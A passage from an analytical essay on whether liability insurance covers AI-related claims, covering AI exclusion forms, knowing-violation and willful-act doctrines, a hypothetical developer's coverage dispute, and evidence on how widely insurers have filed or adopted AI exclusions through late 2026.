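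Better drafting could settle most of these cases in advance. Shumaker suggests that companies negotiate for narrower causation wording and for exceptions where AI is only a tool. Haynes Boone's *AI Exclusions Are Here, but Negotiable* (2026) also encourages policyholders to negotiate. A large company is presumably better placed to do this than the furniture shop.

### Do courts have to read the exclusions narrowly?

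Courts interpret exclusions narrowly and resolve doubts against the insurer. Policyholder Pulse argues that a claim must "plainly and clearly" fall within an AI exclusion, and that it isn't enough for AI to appear somewhere in the facts. On this view, phrases like "arising out of" don't automatically bar cover if the injury could have happened without AI.

Insurers reply that this rule resolves unclear wording but doesn't let judges ignore clear wording. The court in *Boehm*, for example, enforced the endorsement in Event USA's policies despite the agent's reported assurance. *Practice Fusion* also helps insurers, because the court there read "arising out of" broadly in an exclusion.

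Both sides are partly right. The rule will probably matter most in borderline cases, where it could preserve coverage for the manufacturer with the vision system or the shop with the proofread brochure. It's unlikely to help a company that published an image generator's output, because a judge would struggle to find the exclusion unclear in that case.

### Can a mixed lawsuit preserve the defense?

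If any part of a suit is potentially covered, the insurer generally has to defend the whole suit. A photographer might sue a shop over two catalogue pictures, one that an image generator made and one that an employee copied by hand. ISO's exclusion removes cover only for the first picture. The insurer would still have to defend both claims, but it wouldn't have to pay damages for the AI-made picture.

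This argument helps only if the other claim is covered. A newspaper suing a developer might add trademark or breach-of-license claims, but a CGL policy excludes most of those. The developer would need something like an allegation that one of its own advertisements, unrelated to generative AI, reproduced an article, and an AI company probably doesn't publish many advertisements like that.

Insurers can also write exclusions that defeat the argument. ISO's exclusion applies to an injury, so a court can separate one injury from another, but Berkley's applies to loss from a "Claim" that arises out of AI. If the policy defines a claim as the entire lawsuit, one allegation about AI might remove cover for all of it. The insurer's case is even stronger if the exclusion includes the words "in part". Many directors-and-officers policies impose no duty to defend, so the insurer can try to divide the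 legal costs between covered and uncovered allegations.

### Can an exclusion make cover illusory?

Courts sometimes refuse to enforce an exclusion that would "swallow" the cover a policy promises. According to Policyholder Pulse, this argument against AI exclusions should get stronger as AI spreads through marketing, customer service and hiring, because almost any claim will then have some connection to AI. Big "I" cites a report by the consulting firm Bain & Company that 95 percent of US companies already use generative AI. The argument may be strongest for technology companies whose main business is AI.

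The most useful precedent for policyholders is probably the Seventh Circuit's *Citizens Insurance Company of America v. Wynndalco Enterprises, LLC* (2023). Wynndalco faced a suit under an Illinois law that protects biometric data, such as face scans. Its insurer, Citizens, relied on an exclusion for statutory violations that ended in a broad catch-all. Law360's *Why 7th Circ. BIPA Ins. Analysis Is Significant* (2023) reports that the catch-all, read literally, would "all but eliminate" cover for certain claims that the policy elsewhere promised to cover, and that the court mentioned intellectual property claims in particular. The court found the policy ambiguous and held that Citizens had to defend Wynndalco.

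Insurers have two good answers. First, the Seventh Circuit itself accepted that Wynndalco's cover wasn't illusory, because the policy still covered personal and advertising injury under common law, according to Carlton Fields' *Seventh Circuit Declines to Enforce Plain Language of Distribution of Material Exclusion*. Second, Simpson Thacher's *Illinois Appellate Court Rejects Seventh Circuit's Reasoning* (2024) reports that an Illinois appeals court later refused to follow the ruling. The exclusion in that case did "not come close to wholly erasing the insured's coverage", and a conflict with a few provisions of Coverage B wasn't enough to defeat it. The disagreement matters because state law governs insurance contracts, and a federal court is only predicting how the state's highest court would rule.

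AI exclusions also remove less cover than the catch-all in *Wynndalco*. All US copyright claims arise under a statute, so an exclusion for statutory violations could remove the policy's entire copyright cover. CG 40 48 leaves cover for advertisements that people make without AI. A furniture shop that uses an image generator for a few pictures a year would struggle to argue that the remaining cover is illusory.

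An AI developer can argue more convincingly that the exclusion removes nearly everything it wanted from the policy. But the policy might still cover a false arrest at its office or a salesperson's slander of a competitor, and under the Illinois court's reasoning, that could be enough for a court to enforce the exclusion. The developer would have a better case under an errors-and-omissions policy with Berkley's exclusion. That policy covers its products and services, all of which may contain AI, so a judge might reasonably question whether the exclusion leaves any meaningful coverage.

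### Does a new exclusion prove that older policies covered AI?

Insurers would seem to have little reason to exclude something their policies never covered. Crawford calls the new exclusions "a strong indicator" that the industry knows existing policies cover AI-related liabilities. Policyholder Pulse similarly argues that if an insurer needed an AI exclusion in 2026, its 2022 and 2023 policies may have covered AI claims. This argument could be valuable to companies with older occurrence policies.

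Insurers answer that they are only clarifying their intentions. Verisk's Joe Lam described AI exposures as "never contemplated before" in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). PropertyCasualty360 likewise describes the forms as a way to "clarify this intent". But the same article later says that adding any of them will generally reduce coverage because the policy didn't specifically exclude AI before, a statement that policyholders' lawyers can quote against insurers.

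The standard CGL wording covers an infringing advertisement regardless of how the policyholder made it, so it may not matter much whether insurers foresaw image generators.

Insurers have a better reply in the law of evidence. In *Pastor v. State Farm* (2007), the Seventh Circuit refused to let a policyholder use a later revision to show what an earlier policy meant, reasoning that this would discourage companies from clarifying their contracts. Other courts are more willing to consider later changes, so the value of this argument again depends on where the dispute is heard.

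A new exclusion also can't expand the older policy's insuring clause. The furniture shop doesn't need it to, because its 2023 policy already covered infringing advertisements. An AI developer would still have to show that its training copies were in an advertisement, and it can't use a 2026 endorsement to show that.

### The first rulings on AI exclusions

State regulators have reviewed AI exclusions before any court has. Insuraviews examined more than 40,000 forms that insurers filed between January 1 and April 21, 2026. Regulators had approved about 41 percent of the AI exclusions and rejected fewer than 1 percent. In some states, a form takes effect without formal approval if the regulator doesn't object in time. The reasons for rejection included overly broad wording, poor or missing definitions of generative AI, clauses removing the insurer's duty to defend, and conflicts with new state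 AI laws.

Regulators' objections closely resemble the arguments that policyholders will make in court. The low rejection rate suggests that most regulators don't share them, or at least don't think they justify blocking a form. But approval doesn't settle how an exclusion applies to a particular claim, and a judge can still find an approved form ambiguous.

Alana McMullin, a partner at Lathrop GPM, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that there was still no bellwether case on AI exclusions. No ruling appears to have followed by early December. Saxe Doernberger & Vita's *Beyond Privacy and Regulation* also lists the reach of the generative AI exclusion among the questions courts have yet to answer. A Delaware judge ruled in 2026 that insurers needn't defend Meta against suits over social media addiction because the suits alleged deliberate acts, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses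 Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026). That ruling was not based on an AI exclusion.

The lack of rulings isn't surprising. Before a court can interpret ISO's exclusion, an insurer has to add it to a policy, the policyholder has to face a claim over a later injury, and the insurer has to refuse to pay. The two then have to litigate instead of settling. Under an occurrence policy, this process can take years.

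McMullin expects the first disputes to be over directors-and-officers and errors-and-omissions policies, partly because shareholders are already suing companies over what they said about AI. Early disputes are also more likely there because a new exclusion takes effect sooner under claims-made policies. The first ruling may therefore concern a company's statements to investors under wording like Berkley's, and it could leave the meaning of ISO's much shorter sentence undecided.

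## Can an insurer refuse to pay because the company knew?

Even under a policy with no AI exclusion, an insurer can refuse to pay for copyright infringement if the company knew it was violating someone's rights, or hid what it knew when it bought the policy. An employee's harsh opinion usually isn't enough to prove either. A remark like Brent Hecht's about the "theft of labor" would help an insurer mainly if it reached the people who controlled the training or bought the insurance. The rules vary with the policy's wording and state law, so they aren't enough to predict how an insurer would treat Microsoft or OpenAI.

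### Knowing violations under a CGL policy

The standard CGL form excludes personal and advertising injury "caused by or at the direction of the insured" if the insured knew the act would violate another's rights and inflict such an injury. PropertyCasualty360's *CGL Coverage Form* (2008) prints this exclusion, and Hunton quotes a nearly identical one from a later dispute.

A company can copy a work on purpose without knowing that the copying is unlawful. If it sincerely believed in its fair use defense, it didn't know it was violating anyone's rights, even if a judge later rejects the defense. The exclusion matters most to deployers, because a CGL policy probably doesn't cover a training claim anyway. An insurer has a good case for refusing to pay if the manager of a furniture shop recognizes a photographer's work in an AI-made picture and still publishes it, but almost no case if nobody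 at the shop had ever seen the original.

Some versions use different tests. A policy in the records of the City of Everett, Washington, excludes offenses committed with the insured's "consent or acquiescence" and with the expectation of causing injury. That wording could apply to managers who did not order an employee's infringement but let it continue.

An insurer can't avoid Coverage B just by showing that the company acted deliberately, since only Coverage A requires an accident. The Delaware court that ruled against Meta over social media addiction applied California law and held that the intentional design of a platform isn't an accident, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Court Holds That Insurers Have No Duty To Defend* (2026). Some plaintiffs had alleged negligence, but the court looked past that label to Meta's voluntary business decisions, as Law360's *Meta Coverage Ruling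 Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend* explains. Training a model is also a voluntary business decision, but so is publishing an advertisement, and Coverage B can still apply to that.

### Exclusions that require a final ruling

Directors-and-officers, media and tech policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing. Many of these conduct exclusions apply only after a "final adjudication", meaning that a court has found wrongdoing and no appeal remains. Until then the insurer keeps paying for the defense, and if the case settles, normally no court ever makes that finding. Some policies require the finding to come from the original lawsuit, which stops the insurer from suing the policyholder to obtain one.

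Other exclusions apply even if the wrongdoing is only alleged. CivilGEO's tech policy excluded claims over the "actual or alleged gaining of any profit or advantage" to which the company wasn't legally entitled. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Western District of Wisconsin found that this exclusion removed coverage for a competitor's unjust enrichment claim against it.

If a policy covers copyright infringement, courts are reluctant to let a general conduct exclusion take that cover away. Record companies accused Frontier, an internet provider, of ignoring notices that its customers were pirating music. Frontier's policy excluded "intentional or knowing wrongful" acts, and its excess insurers argued that the exclusion applied because contributory infringement (helping someone else infringe) requires knowledge. In *Frontier Communications Holdings, Inc. v. Indian Harbor Insurance Company*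 (2025), Judge Rennie disagreed, reasoning that at least one court had let plaintiffs prove that knowledge by showing reckless disregard, which might not count as "knowing" under the policy. He also pointed out that the insurers had excluded patent infringement and trade secret theft by name, but not copyright infringement.

An AI developer sued over its own copying has a stronger argument than Frontier did, because direct infringement doesn't require any knowledge at all.

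### California's law on willful acts

California Insurance Code section 533 relieves an insurer of liability for "a loss caused by the wilful act of the insured". It applies whatever the policy's wording, so a company can't negotiate it away. Refusing to insure willful misconduct is a general principle of insurance law, but few states have written it into a statute, according to Carlton Fields' *Blowing the Whistle on Willful Misconduct*. The statute is important for AI because many developers are headquartered in California.

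"Willful" has a narrower meaning in section 533 than in copyright law, where it includes reckless disregard. Recklessness isn't enough under section 533, as the Ninth Circuit's *Office Depot, Inc. v. AIG Specialty Insurance Company* (2018) confirmed. Office Depot had faced a suit under California's False Claims Act, which requires only recklessness about whether a claim is true. The court held that liability under that law didn't necessarily involve a willful act, and that the insurer had the burden of proving that one had occurred. (Office Depot still lost in 2020, because of an exclusion for contract claims, according to the law firm Wiley's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Contract Exclusion Bars Coverage for False Claims Act Lawsuit*.)

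Suppose a developer downloads a collection of books without checking where it came from, and the collection turns out to be pirated. A jury might find the infringement reckless and therefore willful, but section 533 wouldn't necessarily bar coverage. If the developer's executives knew that the books were pirated and that the company had no defense, the insurer would have a much stronger argument for refusing to pay.

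The leading decision on section 533 and copyright is probably the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Zurich Ins. Co. (U.S. Branch) v. Killer Music, Inc.* (Beezer, 1993). Killer Music sold a musician's jingles to broadcasters and film studios. After their contract ended, it put some of his unsold songs in a music library without crediting or paying him. He sued, and the company settled for $175,000. Its general liability policy covered copyright infringement, but the insurer, Zurich, argued that the infringement was willful.

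The court held that copyright infringement isn't always willful under section 533, and that Zurich should have defended the suit. An insurer could refuse to defend only by showing that the musician had to prove an intent to harm him, not just an intent to act. Killer Music's president had sworn that he didn't know the songs were in the library. Zurich conceded that infringement can be innocent and that a policy may cover innocent infringement.

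A federal district court in California applied the same principle in 2016 to a company that sold educational software, according to Wiley's *Contract and Willful Acts Exclusions Do Not Preclude Duty to Defend*. A competitor had accused the company of interfering with an author's contract. The complaint didn't include a copyright claim, but the court held that the competitor could have added one. Because that claim was potentially covered, the insurer had to defend the whole suit.

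### When an accusation is enough

More recent Ninth Circuit decisions are worse for policyholders. Creative Artists Agency accused a competitor, United Talent Agency, of stealing its clients and employees, and the two settled. The Ninth Circuit held in 2025 that section 533 barred cover for the settlement and the legal costs, although nobody had proved the accusations. It had ruled in 2023 that the policy's requirement of a final adjudication didn't limit the statute, according to The D&O Diary's *Are Allegations Sufficient to Trigger California Ins Code Section 533* (2025). In another 2023 case, the court applied section 533 to a law firm's settlement of a malicious prosecution suit, according to Wiley's *Ninth Circuit Holds That California Prohibition on Insuring Willful Conduct*.

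The D&O Diary objects that section 533 mentions willful acts, not alleged ones. It warns that professional liability cover would become illusory if accusations alone could bar it, because so many plaintiffs allege deliberate wrongdoing. That's a strong objection to the talent agency decision, but the court's test is narrower than it suggests. According to Wiley's *Alleged Willful Conduct Enough to Bar Coverage*, the test is whether the allegations "necessarily involve a willful act". Most of the claims against United Talent Agency required proof of willful conduct, which direct copyright infringement doesn't.

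An insurer could still point out that the court treated the agency's less culpable acts as "part and parcel" of a scheme to steal clients. If a publisher's complaint described AI training as deliberate theft from beginning to end, the insurer could argue the same about the infringement claim. The developer probably has the better case, because *Killer Music* is a published precedent about copyright, while the talent agency decision is unpublished.

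The definition of a willful act may also have become less favorable to developers. *Killer Music* referred to a "preconceived design to inflict injury". The Ninth Circuit's 2023 decision in the talent agency case also treated as willful an intentional act by someone who knows that damage is highly probable. An insurer might therefore quote an internal prediction that chatbots would take publishers' readers. The developer could answer that losing readers to a lawful competitor isn't damage from infringement, even if the developer predicted it.

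### Claims over other people's infringement

Insurers have a stronger argument about intent when a plaintiff accuses a company of helping others infringe. In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), the Supreme Court held unanimously that an internet provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended customers to use its service to infringe. Chambers' *California*, an overview of insurance law from the insurers' side, argues that insurers therefore shouldn't have to cover contributory infringement, but concedes that no clear precedent supports this for copyright. Its closest example is *TransCore*, a 2009 Pennsylvania decision that denied cover for inducing patent infringement because the policy excluded "knowing" actions.

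*Cox* weakens one of Rennie's reasons for ruling in Frontier's favor, because recklessness is no longer enough for contributory infringement. It doesn't affect his other reason, that the insurers could have excluded copyright by name. *Cox* also has little effect on a claim about training, which concerns copies the developer itself made, but it could affect a claim that a developer designed a chatbot so that users could reproduce articles.

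Cox's dispute with its insurers shows how insurers might use a company's internal memo to avoid paying. The music company BMG sued Cox in 2014 for failing to cut off customers who pirated songs. In 2015, the Lloyd's underwriter Beazley asked a court to rule that it owed Cox nothing, arguing that the suit resulted from "an intentional business policy" rather than from providing internet service. Complete Music Update reports that Beazley relied on a January 2012 letter warning Cox that it risked copyright claims if it didn't forward infringement notices to its customers. Beazley dropped the case a few months later, so no court ruled on the argument.

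Cox settled with BMG and then sued two other insurers, Hiscox and ACE American, for refusing to pay. The Hiscox policy was for claims over media activities and had a $15 million limit that included legal costs, according to TorrentFreak's *Cox Sues Insurers for Failing to Cover Landmark Piracy Lawsuit*. In July 2026, both sides asked for judgment without a trial in a dispute over more than $15 million, according to Law360's *Cox, Insurers Battle For Early Win In Media Coverage Suit*. The court does not appear to have ruled.

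### Punitive awards

Some states, including California and New York, don't let companies insure against punitive damages, on the theory that a wrongdoer should pay its own punishment. Others, such as Delaware, allow it, but many policies exclude punitive damages anyway. Insurers often agree to defend a suit while warning that they won't pay punitive damages. United States Liability Insurance Company did this for a South Dakota hotel owner accused of racial discrimination, according to Insurance Business' *Insurer sues to drop $1.5 million defense over AI-generated email flood*.

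Statutory damages in copyright law complicate this because they both compensate the owner and deter infringement. An award of $750 per work doesn't look much like a punishment. But a jury can award more than $30,000 per work only if the infringement was willful, so an insurer could argue that anything above that amount is punitive.

Suppose a jury awards $50,000 for each of 1,000 works, for a total of $50 million. The insurer might argue that $20 million of this is punitive. If the policy's limit is $10 million, the argument saves the insurer nothing, because the remaining $30 million is still three times the limit. The argument matters more in a small case. If a jury awards $150,000 for one photograph, the insurer might offer to pay only $30,000.

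### What the company knew when it bought the policy

Many claims-made policies contain a prior-knowledge condition, which removes cover if the company knew before a specified date of conduct that it could reasonably expect to lead to a claim. That date is often the start of the company's first policy with that insurer, so a company that switches insurers may lose cover for older conduct.

An insurer doesn't have to prove willfulness to use this condition. A developer can honestly believe it will win on fair use and still expect a publisher to sue. A memo predicting public anger over training, as one of Hecht's remarks did, could therefore be good evidence that a company expected lawsuits, even if it's poor evidence of willfulness.

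In CGL policies, Coverage A has provisions about injury that the company knew of before the policy began, but Coverage B doesn't, as PropertyCasualty360 noted in 2008.

The insurer may also use its application form to ask about possible claims. If the company answers falsely, the insurer may be able to rescind the policy, which means canceling it from the beginning and returning the premium. Unlike an exclusion, rescission removes cover for every claim, including those unrelated to the false answer.

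Some policies define the application to include past submissions, financial statements and filings with regulators as well as the form itself, according to Skidmore (2024) in *5 Issues for Policyholders Pursuing Recovery Litigation To Consider*. He warns that this usually helps the insurer, because an error in any of those documents can put cover at risk. But it could occasionally help a developer whose annual report warned investors about copyright suits over training, because the insurer would struggle to argue that the developer had hidden the risk.

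To justify refusing to pay, a false statement usually has to be material, meaning roughly that the truth would have changed whether the insurer sold the policy or what it charged. Some state laws and policies also require a connection between the false statement and the claim. By 2024, any underwriter of AI developers should have known that publishers were suing over training, so it would have learned little from a scientist's view that training resembles theft. If the developer said that it used only licensed data while its engineers were downloading pirated books, the statement would almost certainly be material. For this reason, Policyholder Pulse advises companies to be careful what they tell insurers about their AI controls.

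Materiality may become easier to test as insurers automate their decisions. Skidmore suggests that if an algorithm approved the policy, the policyholder can investigate how it decided. A court might then be able to rerun the algorithm with the correct answer on the application instead of relying on an underwriter's recollection. If the price stays the same, the insurer has a weak case for rescission.

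### Whose knowledge counts?

A company knows things only through its people, so courts need rules for imputation, which means treating a person's knowledge as the company's. Under general agency law, courts usually impute to a company what an employee learns about matters within that employee's job. An engineer's knowledge that a dataset is pirated might therefore be imputed to the company if the engineer's job was to choose training data.

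Insurance policies often narrow the rule by naming the people whose knowledge counts. In Frontier's policy, the duty to report a claim began when an "executive officer" became aware of it. Other policies list specific positions, such as the chief executive, chief financial officer and general counsel. A policy that refers only to "the insured" is more open to dispute, because employees can also count as insureds for work they do for the company.

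A research director probably isn't an executive officer. The standard CGL form limits that term to people holding posts created by the company's charter, bylaws or similar documents, and most companies don't create research posts that way. If the policy has no such limit, the director's duties matter more than the title. What a director knew would matter much more if they approved the training data than if they studied AI's effects on society and had no say in what the company copied.

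If the director emailed the memo containing this opinion to the general counsel, the insurer can argue that the general counsel knew of the concern from that day. The list of recipients may therefore matter more than the memo's wording.

Section 533 raises a similar problem. A company that is liable only because of an employee's willful act may still have cover, since the statute applies to the willful act "of the insured". Cover is less likely if the company's leaders approved the act. Training a large model costs so much that senior executives normally approve it, so a developer would struggle to blame the copying on a junior employee. It could still argue that the executives believed the copying was lawful.

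### Defense costs and settlements

An insurer that suspects a knowing violation will usually defend the suit under a "reservation of rights", a letter warning that it may later refuse to pay a judgment or settlement. In the Frontier case, even the excess insurers accepted that their argument about deliberate acts wouldn't remove the duty to pay for the defense. Rennie ordered a defense against the record companies' claims but didn't decide whether the insurers had to pay toward Frontier's settlement.

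The duty to defend can also continue after the only covered claim is dismissed. In April 2026, a federal court in California held that an insurer had to keep defending a building owner in that situation, according to Crowell's *California Court Upholds Insurer’s Duty to Defend After Covered Claim Is Dismissed* (2026).

A reservation of rights creates a conflict of interest between the insurer and the company. Both want to win the lawsuit, but if they lose, the insurer would prefer a finding that the company knowingly infringed, while the company would prefer a finding that it was careless. In this situation, California law often lets the company choose its own lawyer at the insurer's expense.

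If the jury finds only that the infringement was "willful", its verdict doesn't show whether the company knew it was infringing or was reckless. The insurer and the company may then need a second lawsuit to settle that question.

A judge approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors (Brittain, 2026, *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit*). The settlement ended the case without a jury finding on willfulness. After a settlement like that, an insurer that wants to refuse payment because the company knew has to prove that knowledge in a separate case, unless the policy or a statute such as section 533 lets it rely on the allegations. The insurer may also be unable to pay first and recover the money later. Two insurers each paid $25 million toward settling a Hurricane Sandy lawsuit and reserved the right to recover the money, but a Delaware court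 applying New York law ruled in 2026 that they couldn't because their policies didn't provide for it (Santiago, 2026, *Delaware court blocks insurers from clawing back $50 million Sandy settlement*).

The insurer may not owe the whole settlement even if the company knew nothing. Killer Music's $175,000 settlement ended the lawsuit and bought the rights to the songs. Later courts have read the decision as requiring the parties to separate the price of those rights from the damages for infringement. An AI developer that settles with a publisher and receives a license for future training would face the same problem.

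### A developer with a damaging memo

Suppose a developer in California trained a model on news articles in 2023. In March 2024, its research director emailed two colleagues that publishers would call the training theft and might be right. That July, the developer bought a tech errors-and-omissions policy that covered copyright claims over training. The policy had a $10 million limit, including legal costs. It excluded knowing violations of law, but only once a final adjudication established them. The application asked whether any executive officer knew of circumstances likely to lead to a copyright claim, and the chief financial officer answered no. A newspaper sued for direct infringement in 2025, and its lawyers found the email a year later.

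The insurer would first look for a reason to rescind the policy. If none of the executive officers had seen the email or had any other reason to expect a claim, the developer's "no" was true. It may be hard to believe that an AI developer's officers had no reason to expect a claim in mid-2024, after the New York Times had sued OpenAI. But if every underwriter also knew about such suits, the insurer would have trouble showing that a "yes" would have changed its decision. A broad prior-knowledge condition would be more dangerous to the developer, because the insurer wouldn't need to show that a different answer would have mattered.

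If the policy remains valid, the insurer has to defend the suit, because the newspaper can win without proving that the developer knew anything. The outcome of the suit determines what else the insurer owes.

| How the lawsuit ends | What the insurer probably owes |
|---|---|
| The developer wins on fair use | Legal costs only |
| The parties settle | Legal costs and the part of the settlement that pays for past infringement, unless section 533 applies |
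| The jury finds infringement but not willfulness | Legal costs and damages |
| The jury finds willful infringement without saying whether it was reckless or knowing | Legal costs. The two sides may have to litigate over the damages. |
| The jury finds that executives knew they were infringing, and the developer loses its appeals | Legal costs up to that point, but no damages |

If legal costs come to $4 million, $6 million of the limit remains. Suppose the parties settle for $8 million, of which $3 million buys a license for future training. The insurer would then owe $5 million toward the settlement, leaving the developer to pay for the license. (This ignores the retention.)

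The research director's email probably wouldn't change that result, because it shows one scientist's doubts about a disputed legal question. The insurer would have a far stronger case if the director had written to the chief technology officer that the articles came from a pirated archive and that the company had no plausible defense for using them, and the officer had replied "use them anyway".

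## How far have insurers withdrawn, and did the filings cause it?

By December 2026, more than 60 US insurance groups had asked state regulators to let them exclude AI from some of their policies. Nobody appears to have counted the policies that actually contain an exclusion, and the available evidence suggests that most still don't. The unsealed Microsoft and OpenAI documents can't have started this retreat, because ISO published its exclusions 14 months before the documents became public. They could have added to it since, but no insurer appears to have cited them as a reason. (From here on, a "filing" is a policy form that an insurer submits to a state regulator, not a court document.)

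### From the first exclusions to December 2026

Hamilton's exclusion may be the oldest that has become public. Hamilton probably wrote it before February 2024, because it lists Bard as an example and Google dropped that name that month. Most of the activity came later. The table combines dates from Rosanes (2026), *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*; PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*; and *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

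| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2025 | WR Berkley introduces its "absolute" exclusion. |
| July 2025 | ISO publishes six generative AI forms, including the three for general liability policies. |
| August 2025 | Insurers start filing the ISO forms. Anthropic announces its settlement with authors late in the month. |
| November 23, 2025 | The Financial Times reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators to let them exclude AI. |
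| January 2026 | The ISO forms for general liability take effect. |
| February 2026 | Monthly filings reach a peak of 413. |
| April 23, 2026 | The Information, a technology publication, reports that regulators have approved more than 80 percent of requests to exclude AI. |
| July 31, 2026 | The most recent count of filings ends, at 4,078 records. |
| September 17, 2026 | The publishers' brief quoting Microsoft and OpenAI employees becomes public. |
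| September 18, 2026 | Insurance Business reports that insurers are "backing away". |

The idea that insurers were backing away also predated September. Ross used almost the same phrase about traditional insurers and AI in February, in an article based mainly on an interview with the head of Testudo, which sells AI cover.

### Filing a form, attaching it and denying a claim

The published figures cover only filings, the first of several steps before an exclusion costs a policyholder money. An insurer files the exclusion form in each state where it wants to use it, then waits for the regulator to approve it or for the deadline for objections to pass. It then has to attach the form to a particular company's policy, usually at renewal. Even then, the company loses money only if it has a claim and the insurer refuses to pay because of the exclusion.

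The largest count comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors. It found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions across 49 states and the District of Columbia, up from zero in mid-2025, and 2,369 were already in force. Nearly all the records concerned insurance that small businesses commonly buy, such as general liability, umbrella and errors-and-omissions policies.

These numbers sound larger than they are because insurers file state by state. If each record is one form in one state, an insurance group that filed three forms in 50 jurisdictions would create 150 records, and about 27 such groups would account for the total. But one record can eventually affect a huge number of customers. A form in force in Texas could be on every policy an insurer sells there or on none.

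Some coverage has confused permission to use an exclusion with its use in policies. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), published a day before the unsealing, relies on the same 2,369 records. Those records are permissions to use a form, and they cover several types of insurance besides CGL. They don't show that the exclusion is on thousands of CGL policies, though it may well be, since the United States has millions of business policies.

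Insurers often file forms they have no immediate plan to use. Big "I" describes a filed exclusion as a "back-pocket tool" that an insurer may attach only to its riskiest customers' policies. Filing early also starts the regulator's review sooner, so the form is ready if the insurer wants it later.

Insuraviews found that seven large insurers filed more than 60 percent of the generative AI exclusions submitted between January and late April 2026, with Liberty Mutual and AXA alone filing almost 28 percent. About 40 percent of the exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, and its presenters expected insurers selling primary policies to follow. One presenter thought the pattern looked like "a coordinated market adjustment", but insurers that all start from ISO's forms would produce similar filings without coordinating.

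Pending filings probably explain much of the gap between the two published approval rates. The Insuraviews data ended with about 41 percent of filings approved, and two days later The Information reported more than 80 percent. Insuraviews found hardly any rejections, so more than half of its filings were still undecided, and excluding them would give a much higher rate.

### What the named insurers have said

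AIG has given the clearest public answer. In a filing with the Illinois regulator, it called generative AI a "wide-ranging technology" and said events leading to claims would "likely increase over time". But it told the Financial Times that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions at that time, according to PYMNTS. CSIS described the same position in 2026, and AIG doesn't appear to have announced a change. Rosanes's September article nevertheless lists AIG among insurers under the statement that "adoption moved quickly".

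WR Berkley wrote its own exclusion rather than waiting for ISO's, which suggests that the company intended to use it. It isn't clear whether Berkley has done so, or for which customers. Insurance Journal tried to ask Berkley about the exclusion in July 2026 but couldn't reach the company. The published accounts of the Financial Times article include no reply from Great American.

Several other large insurers have filed AI exclusions, including Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway, Tokio Marine, Fairfax Financial, Liberty Mutual and CNA. None of them appears to have said publicly how often it adds them to policies. Chubb's filing seems inconsistent with its guide for risk managers, which treats AI as multiplying risks that companies already insure against. The two are compatible if Chubb wants the exclusion only for unusual customers, but that's a guess.

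Mosaic, a specialist insurer, covers some software that includes AI but has declined to insure the risks of large language models such as ChatGPT. Dennis Bertram, its head of cyber insurance for Europe, told the Financial Times that AI was "too much of a black box". A refusal like this requires no exclusion and does not appear in the filing data. CSIS reports that some insurers are using sublimits to cap AI losses under cyber and errors-and-omissions policies. These sublimits appear in the data only if the insurer has to file a new form.

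No denial of a claim under one of the new AI exclusions appears to have become public. Insurers and policyholders usually keep such disputes private until one of them sues, so insurers may already have denied some claims this way.

### How many policies contain an AI exclusion?

The people best placed to know how many insurers have adopted the ISO exclusions haven't given a number. In April 2026, John Farley, who runs the cyber practice at the broker Gallagher, said that "a few carriers" were starting to adopt them, according to Business Insurance's *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge* (2026). In July, Verisk's Joe Lam told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many were doing so. The lawyer Alana McMullin told the magazine that it might stay unclear how widely the exclusions were used until renewals came in, but she expected insurers to adopt some version quickly.

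The think-tank report that Rosanes covered on September 18 found that most insurers' wording was silent on AI and that the market had no clear standard. In November, Gallagher also described most policies as silent. These accounts don't contradict the filing data, since an insurer can have an approved exclusion and still sell policies without it. Phillips (2026) wrote in *The Cyber Insurance Industry’s AI Blind Spot* in November that more than 60 insurance groups had filed AI exclusions, but that not all had put them into use.

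Others say the retreat has already reached most businesses. In an interview reported in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, chief executive of DLTASKOP, said companies had lost AI protection they assumed their general liability or cyber policies provided, often without notice. But she also warned that a filed exclusion isn't necessarily in use. That warning is better supported than her claim about lost protection, for which she gave no count of policies.

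Kenneally's company sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, and she isn't the only source with a commercial interest. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading through CGL and errors-and-omissions policies, and Insurance Business tagged the article with Testudo's name. Testudo also supplied the lawsuit figures in Gallagher's study, as Carrier Management (2026) points out in an editor's note, and CSIS uses the same figures. All three accounts therefore rely on Testudo, which benefits if businesses think they are uninsured, so they don't independently confirm each other.

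Law firms that represent policyholders, by contrast, want courts to find that ordinary policies cover AI losses, so they tend to stress how much cover remains. Jones Day, for example, wrote in April 2026 that insurers were only "beginning" to add exclusions. Brokers earn money by arranging cover and advising clients about gaps in it. These interests don't make any source wrong, but people who sell AI cover do estimate a larger withdrawal than people who litigate over old policies, as their incentives would suggest.

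Surveys don't establish how far insurers have withdrawn. In mid-2025, the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the Lloyd's market and warned that most answers reflected opinion rather than data. Insurers often didn't know whether their customers were using AI. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries. More than 90 percent wanted cover designed for AI risks, which shows strong demand but not how much cover they had lost.

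CSIS also reproduces a Geneva Association table that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of insurance. The table marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, and CSIS calls it "the visualization of the retreat". It is weak evidence of a retreat because it dates from October 2025, before the ISO forms took effect, and adapts even older work by the broker Aon. Different policies have also always covered different risks. If only one type of policy covered each of the 14 risks, 98 of the 112 combinations would be without coverage, but a company that bought all eight policies would still be covered for every risk.

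### January 2027 renewals and reinsurance

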